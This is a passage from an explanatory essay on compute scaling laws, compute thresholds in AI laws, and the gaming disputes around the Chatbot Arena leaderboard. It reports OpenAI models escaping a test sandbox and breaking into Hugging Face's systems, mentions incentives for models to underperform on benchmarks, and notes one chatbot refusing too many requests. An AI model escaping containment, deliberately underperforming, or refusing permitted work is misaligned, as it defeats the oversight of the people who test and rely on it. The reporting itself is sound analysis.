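Researchers can estimate compute without counting individual operations. When a model reads one token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much again. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, this gives

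C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of N, because the results then fell on a much cleaner line. They also warned that constants such as C_c depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. They measured loss mainly on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. So a laboratory could use such a law to forecast the loss of its next model, but not to compare its models with another laboratory's.

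### Smaller models and more text

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.4 times as many parameters but be trained on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

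Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, varying the size from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and the text from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the limited size of the model and the limited amount of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model too small for its text cannot represent everything that could be learned from it, while one too large has parameters that are never properly trained. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, so that with ten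 times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute that DeepMind had spent on an earlier model, Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for limited model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
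| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most other tests. It scored 67.5% on a large collection of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%, though it had a quarter as many parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to a training setting in the 2020 experiments that made short runs look worse than they needed to. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of it to leaving vocabulary parameters, which make up a large share of a small model, out of the count. If they are right, a way of counting that researchers adopted to get a cleaner trend line helped persuade companies to build models several times larger than they should have been.

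The 2022 constants are not settled either. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data read off one of the paper's charts, they put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Companies use it in roughly that way, fitting a new curve to their own small models and extending it to the next large one.

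### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the technical report OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The team measured loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. The team also successfully forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of a programming test, but wrote that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

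Such a forecast is useful to a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run, because engineers know that something has gone wrong if the loss comes out above the curve. But outsiders could not use the forecast, because OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on its chart and withheld the real figure and the model's size from the report, citing competition and safety.

Since then, the leading American companies have published test scores and accounts of their safety testing with new models, but usually not the loss, the number of parameters or the training compute. Companies that let people download their models often give the numbers of parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the compute. The EU's AI Act requires developers to record training compute for the authorities, but not to publish it. California's law requires large developers to publish how they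 manage catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

### What loss does not predict

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which a fall in loss did not seem to bring a known set of new abilities, which meant that a forecast of loss might not be enough for safety purposes. On tasks such as arithmetic, small and somewhat larger models scored at or near the level of guessing, until at some size the scores rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. This worried people who studied risk, because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

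Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily as its loss falls. If mistakes in different digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is its chance of getting a single digit right, raised to the tenth power.

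| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The last column alone shows almost nothing and then a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

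The last column of the table is still a valid measure. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, so someone using the model would experience a real and fairly abrupt change. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument allows earlier warning, since a forecaster who counts correct digits can see the change coming. This helps only if somebody has thought of the ability in advance and found a gradual way to score it, which is harder for an ability like planning a cyberattack than for addition.

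The scoring rule does not explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and found that on some tests, even with gradual scoring, the models did no better than guessing until their loss dropped below a certain value. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

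More recent work tries to predict task scores directly, with mixed success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow, and that average loss hides differences between individual tokens. Its method trains a second network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens, and across 66 tasks it did 44% better than the usual curve based on average loss.

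How well compute or loss predicts ability depends heavily on the training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares models trained with equal compute on different text and finds that they score differently on tests of common sense and reasoning, so no formula can reliably predict ability from compute alone. Loss tracks ability much more closely when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which it did so across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer. Loss hardly tracked ability across tokenizers in Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 networks, but those networks were probably too close in ability to show a relationship.

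A regulator, unfortunately, has to compare models from different companies, which train on different and mostly secret text.

### Effective compute in company policies

Several people who worked on the 2020 paper, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, later left OpenAI and helped found a rival, Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that used compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies in December 2023 and May 2024, respectively.

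These policies used "effective compute", which counts better methods as additional compute. Suppose a company finds a technique that reaches the same loss with half the operations. A model trained with 10^25 operations using the new technique then has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25, because the old technique would have needed that many operations to reach the same loss. In practice, a company can find a model's effective compute by measuring its loss and reading off the compute at which the old curve reaches that loss. The last column below shows how far the loss would fall between one round of tests and the next, calculated with the 2020 exponent.

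| Company | Increase in effective compute that called for new tests | Corresponding fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times | 3.4% |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 6.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 8.6% |

The multiples look like practical compromises. Frequent testing is expensive and slows development, but if tests are too far apart, a model could acquire a dangerous ability unnoticed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for new tests after three months, regardless of compute, because a company can improve a model after its main training run using very little compute.

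Compute here determined only when to test, and the test results determined whether a model was considered dangerous. That is a modest and sensible use of a scaling law. If abilities sometimes appear abruptly, models should be tested often, and loss is a reasonable way to space the tests. But only the company can calculate effective compute, because nobody else knows its methods or its loss.

The policies were also voluntary. The companies have since revised them, and their risk reports now rely more on direct tests, including tests of how long a task a model can complete. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines.

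### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order gave no reason for these numbers and described them as temporary, until the Commerce Department worked out something better. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The main threshold was about five times that, high enough to exclude GPT-4 but low enough to cover the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

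The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, and the European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The preamble describes compute as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, and the research supports that description.

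California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted by KQED. Newsom then convened an expert group, co-led by Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *California’s new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the group criticized fixed thresholds because they can miss a risky small model and catch a harmless large one.

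Three months later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which again used the 10^26 compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally differed, but a March 2026 amendment aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. In both states the heavier duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* estimates that New York's law covers only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

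| Measure | Compute line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, plus cost | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposed federal bill, 2026 | 10^25 | Draft |

The White House offered the compute threshold as a stopgap in an order that is no longer in force. The threshold is now state law, though people still argue openly about whether compute is the right measure.

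### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a detailed case for using compute thresholds. Compute rises roughly with ability, and because it is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer can calculate it before training starts. Outsiders can partly check it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and a cloud company knows how many it has rented out and for how long.

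No test of ability has all these advantages, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. By then its developer has paid to train it, and someone may already have stolen it or started using it inside the company. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries, and developers usually do the testing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism of compute thresholds, and says legislators use them mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out models that may be dangerous.

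California's statute makes these practical reasons explicit. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the answer. These are close to the reasons Porter gives for trust in numbers. They are good reasons for a rule about who must report, but they do not show that a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous or that one trained with 10^24 is safe.

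*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny. The laws mostly follow this advice. In California, training a model with more than 10^26 operations does not bar its release.

Even a count of operations involves conventions. The laws count multiplying two 8-bit numbers the same as multiplying two more precise 32-bit numbers, though modern chips multiply 8-bit numbers much faster. But disagreements over such conventions might change the total by a few per cent or perhaps a factor of two, which matters only for models near the threshold.

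### Ways around the line

Better algorithms are probably the greatest threat to a fixed compute threshold. Based partly on perplexities from the Penn Treebank, Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. Models as capable as those the US order was meant to cover would by now fall below even the European threshold.

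In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model that fell well below the EU's compute threshold but had reported scores comparable to those of leading closed models of the time. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

Regulators could respond by changing the threshold. The EU's Commission can do this itself, and the Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change it. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the growth of the largest models is a reason to raise it.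 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold, while one who wants to cover every model with the abilities that seemed worrying in 2023 should lower it.

That choice is behind the current argument in Washington. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Few start-ups spend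 $14 million on a single training run today, but the price keeps falling, so Sacks's prediction is plausible. How much it matters depends on the duties the bill imposes. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

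A developer might also try to stay under the compute threshold by splitting up the work, for example by improving an existing model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 deals with this by adding the compute used in the original training to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's answers, is harder to deal with. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability with far less compute of its own. New York's original bill covered small models distilled from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). California's law has no such clause, and New York has since aligned its own law with California's. The preamble to the EU Act counts the compute used to generate artificial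 training data, which should cover at least some distillation.

No compute threshold in force counts the operations a model performs in use. This mattered little in 2023, but since late 2024 companies have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and the same model can do much better on hard questions when given more time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* lists this extra computation among the techniques that could let a developer make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. Adding it to the total would be awkward because it depends on the customer and happens after the total is needed to apply the law.

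Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of counting operations. It covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier for a court to understand, but better algorithms reduce both the cost and the compute needed for a given ability.

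The EU Act has the most flexible answer. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. This could include a distilled model, or one that does well by using a lot of compute to answer each question. The Commission may consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. A company above the line can argue that its model is an exception. However, the Commission may have to rely on the benchmarks whose validity Raji and others question, and a company that wants to avoid designation has a reason to make its model do badly on them.

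An incident in July 2026 suggests that these laws may have a greater weakness than their compute thresholds. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. SB 53 was written for large developers like OpenAI, but KQED reports that the law did not require the company to tell the state, because nobody had died or been injured, the harm was not catastrophic and the law exempts safety evaluations of this kind. In November, state officials recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

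## Chatbot leaderboard ratings from human votes

Customers can't tell from loss or training compute which chatbot gives better answers. In spring 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a website called Chatbot Arena, where anyone could put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. They turned the votes into ratings like those of chess players and published a ranking. The site now belongs to a company called Arena, which investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

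### Why the founders borrowed the chess rating

The founders belonged to LMSYS, a research collective that had just released its own chatbot, Vicuna. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that new open chatbots were coming out every week and nobody had a good way to compare them. Writing a program that marks answers to open-ended questions is very hard. LMSYS had used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge when it launched Vicuna, but that didn't give it a ranking it could keep adding models to.

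The group wanted a ranking that could handle many models, even when there weren't enough votes to compare every pair, and that could place a new model after fairly few votes. It also wanted a "unique order", in which any two models were either tied or one ranked higher. The Elo rating system used in chess seemed to meet all these requirements, and Anthropic had already used it in a paper on its own language models.

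One chatbot may be better at computer code and another at letters of condolence, so ranking them in a unique order requires weighing one skill against the other. The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models had avoided this by reporting many metrics side by side. In the Arena, the mix of questions visitors ask determines the weights.

### From one vote to a table

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, vote for one, or declare a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and does not count votes cast after the names are shown.

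At first LMSYS updated the ratings after each vote, as a chess federation does after each game. A chatbot rated 1000 had an expected score of 0.36 against one rated 1100, so with a K-factor of 4, a win raised its rating by about 2.6 points and lowered its opponent's by the same amount.

The first table, published on 3 May 2023, ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes collected in a week. Vicuna came first with 1169 and a model from Stability AI came last with 858, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 86% for Vicuna between the two. The nine ratings average almost exactly 1000, as expected if every model starts at 1000 and each vote only moves points from one model to another. None of the leading commercial chatbots was in the table yet. LMSYS ran the contest and had also built Vicuna, but voters did not know which model was which.

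### The Bradley-Terry model

Updating after each vote makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes, because recent ones count for more. This is useful in chess because players improve and decline. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update on LMSYS's project, reported considerable variability in the ratings. LMSYS had tried different values of K, then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results. Because a given version of a chatbot normally stays the same and LMSYS had all the votes, it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of all competitors at once. The model is named after two statisticians who described it in 1952.

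Each model i has a strength π_i, a positive number, and the probability that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A computer searches for the chatbot strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result.

The fitted ratings usually match the votes only approximately. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 votes out of 100. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, because if A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 3 to 2, the formula makes A's odds against C 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of winning. The best fit puts A 47 rating points above B, and B 47 above C. This predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time.

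The model itself yields only the ratios between strengths, and everything that makes the results look like chess ratings comes afterwards:

R_i = 400 × log10(π_i) + constant

The 400 is the divisor from the chess formula, and the constant is as arbitrary as the level of Elo's scale. For a long time the Arena's published code set the constant so that one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, always scored 1114. LMSYS still headed the column "Arena Elo Rating" after it stopped using Elo's updates. The name was partly justified, because the Bradley-Terry model and the chess formula describe the same curve.

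A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to one, which is a win rate of 64%. A lead of 11 points means odds of 1.065 to one, which is a win rate of 51.6%. Neighbouring models near the top of the table are often about that close, so a visitor who tried both would not notice which one ranked higher.

Partly for this reason, Arena changed how it reports ranks in November 2025. It now gives each model a raw rank, which allows no ties and is easier to quote in a headline, and a "rank spread", which shows the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error.

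### A contest without rules

Unlike chess, where checkmate settles who won, the Arena has no rule that defines a win. A visitor may vote for the more accurate answer, the friendlier one or the one quicker to read, without giving a reason. Someone who asks about tax law may well be unable to tell which answer is right.

The evidence on how well people judge is mixed. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a fuller paper by the founders, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and that visitors' questions were varied enough to tell models apart. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. These findings are compatible, since experts and crowds may agree partly because they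 share weaknesses.

The visitors also choose the questions. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Software developers seem to be heavily represented, and a limit of 12,000 characters keeps out long documents. The mix of questions also changes over time. Prompts in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian could have gained on its rivals without improving.

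The Arena has responded by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of question. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes eight based on occupations, such as law and medicine, and one for "expert" prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. A rating in one ranking does not carry over to another, as with ratings from separate pools of chess players. In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ranking for building web pages by 196 points, a lead it did not have in ordinary conversation.

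LMSYS had to deal with the effects of changing conditions early on. Until December 2023, it counted two versions of GPT-4 as one model. When it separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that people would prefer the older one 57% of the time. The gap may have reflected a real preference, but LMSYS also suggested that its visitors had changed over the summer, or that the older version had an unfair advantage because it had never faced the newer models. LMSYS put the older version back in the Arena, where it still did well over its first 1,000 new votes.

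### Separating style from content

In July 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of the Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed some of the votes the model had won, and said that anyone who read the leaderboard as a measure of peak ability would have expected it to be nowhere near the top three. The model wrote in lists with plenty of line breaks, and one of its main rivals, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused slightly too many requests.

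Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, responded in August with a method called style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry fit. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × (difference in style)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Style here means the length of an answer and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it has. Each of these four features has its own weight g, and the computer estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from the votes. The fitted strengths are estimates of how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

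Length mattered far more than formatting. An answer whose length advantage was one standard deviation above average won about 56% of votes against an equally strong model, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B up.

These corrected ratings are probably closer to what most readers think the table measures, but they don't fully separate quality from style. A longer answer sometimes covers something the shorter one left out, and the method can't distinguish that extra content from padding. The ratings also depend on which features researchers choose to count as style. In 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to those features after noticing that recent models seemed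 more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. This change in the models looks like reactivity, although companies had other reasons to make their chatbots sound warm, such as keeping customers. The Arena eventually made the style-controlled table its default.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The most thorough criticism of the Arena came in April 2025 from a group led by researchers at Cohere, whose own models were in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 243 models from 42 providers, using records of two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere had started asking questions in November 2024, when one of its models seemed to appear in the Arena less often than its rivals' models did. During those discussions, it learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model there at once.

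The group looked for these private versions by collecting about 5,800 randomly sampled contests between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had made it. It attributed 10 private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, all 27 tested in March, shortly before the release of Llama 4. The Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta. The small company Reka had one, and no university laboratory had any. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves.

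A company that tests many versions of a model can publish only the best score. The Arena allowed this, although ImageNet's organisers had penalised Baidu for seeking a similar advantage.

Singh and colleagues also found that the companies with the most models got the most data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the Arena's test data and Google's 19.2%. A model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Each contest shows a company what real users ask, and some of those questions recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

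To test how much such data helps a model, the group trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of Arena conversations in its training data. It compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
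|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, and the multiple-choice score fell slightly.

The remaining complaint was about retired models. The Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but the group found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. It simulated four models whose strengths differed between two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on one task but 20% on the other. The simulated visitors asked mostly about one task at first and mostly about the other later. When a single model left halfway through, the final order of the four changed. LMSYS had suspected this problem with its two versions of GPT-4. In another simulation, with too few comparisons linking groups of models, the fitted ratings put four out of seven models in the wrong places.

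### The Arena's reply

The organisation behind the Arena, by then called LMArena, answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many versions as it liked if there was capacity, and that large laboratories tested more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

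Anonymous testing was no secret. LMSYS (2024) had published its policy, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, pointed to it in April 2024, when a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared in the Arena and turned out to be OpenAI's. In April 2025 Arena (2025) celebrated having run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. But Arena also promised in the reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple versions, which suggests that the old one did not. A university group reading the rules in 2024 would have had trouble working out that it could enter 27 versions and publish only one.

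The dispute over shares of data was mostly about which models to call open. LMArena objected to the figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had used the lower figure (8.9% in their paper) only for fully open-source models, and had counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not deny that it showed some models far more often than others. It said that it favoured the best ones to make the site more enjoyable, which is a reasonable way to run a website but gives the leading companies more data.

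The Arena had a better case on the training experiment. ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, so a 112% gain there does not establish an equal gain in the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but that figure comes from models that companies built for many purposes, and a model trained on Arena prompts might do better on ArenaHard than with real visitors. The word "overfitting" also seems too strong, because training on real users' questions ought to make a chatbot better at answering such questions, and the multiple-choice score hardly moved. The experiment does show that the data is valuable, so unequal access to it matters.

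### What the best of many scores is worth

The sharpest disagreement was over how much a company gains by publishing only its best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this with model versions whose ratings varied around 1200. They reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text. LMArena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with the Arena because the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves. LMArena calculated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

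One can check this roughly by assuming that all the versions are equally good, so their ratings differ only by luck. Against opponents of the same strength, a rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The table shows how far the luckiest version's rating would be above its true value, on average.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
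|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The calculation ignores ties, which reduce the effect of luck, so the Arena's figure of 11 points looks about right. Luck alone could not produce a gain of 100 points with this many votes.

Cohere's own test is consistent with the smaller figures. In March 2025 the company entered two identical copies of a model without telling the Arena, and they scored 1069 and 1052. The Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, and chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a gain that would change only a few votes in a hundred can still move a model up several places when scores are close.

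Luck is not the only reason that different versions of a model score differently. When Cohere entered two different candidates for the same release, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, and if it is real, it will not shrink as votes accumulate. The Arena says a benchmark should work this way because it helps companies find their best models. Critics reply that the method finds the version Arena visitors like best, and that a company allowed one entry will lose to a company with slightly worse models that is allowed twenty. Both claims are true. The critics showed that the contest was uneven, but they exaggerated how many points this added to scores, at least in the summary that most people read.

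The Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the new score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Meta, which had tested 27 versions, would have received the label, but Google, with 10, would not. The critics had asked for much more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and permanent publication of every score. The Arena offered neither in its reply, and said it had always published results only for models available to the public. Singh and colleagues presented essentially the same findings at NeurIPS later that year.

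### Llama 4

Meta gave the critics their best example before *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. On 5 April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model with publicly downloadable weights, and advertised a rating of 1417, second in the Arena behind a Google model. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". This version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, and people who downloaded the model found that their copy behaved differently.

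Three days later the Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that the version it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta "should have made it clearer". The Arena also changed its rules and added the version that people could download, which entered the table in 32nd place.

A drop of 30 places is far more than a company can gain by picking the luckiest of 27 scores. As far as anyone has shown, both ranks were accurate, in that visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers. The error was attaching the experimental version's score to a different product. The episode shows how far a company can move up the table by making its model write in a way that voters like. Meta's engineers presumably thought the downloadable version was better for most purposes, since they released it instead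 of the experimental one.

### How outsiders took up the score

Willison's blog records how quickly reporters began using the ranking to cover AI. Ars Technica ran the headline "The king is dead" in March 2024, when Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 in the Arena. That July, its reporter Benj Edwards wrote that conventional benchmarks were not necessarily scientifically sound and that a vote-based ranking was a better way to judge new models. In November, Google and OpenAI models took first place from each other three times in about a week. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that both companies were testing several versions at once, because developing a new model takes longer than a day.

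In March 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and described the changes in a single tweet, which listed "fewer emojis" among the improvements. Willison complained about the lack of detail, but wrote that "this really is an update worth knowing about" because the new version had reached second place in the Arena.

The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi also rely on the ranking. They let people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month, and settle the bets using the Arena's text leaderboard. A bet needs a source that gives one clear answer on a fixed date, and the Arena's founders had designed their ranking to give a unique order. The question on Polymarket's page is only which company has the best model, but the rules have had to specify whether style control is on, because the setting can change the winner.

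### From university project to company

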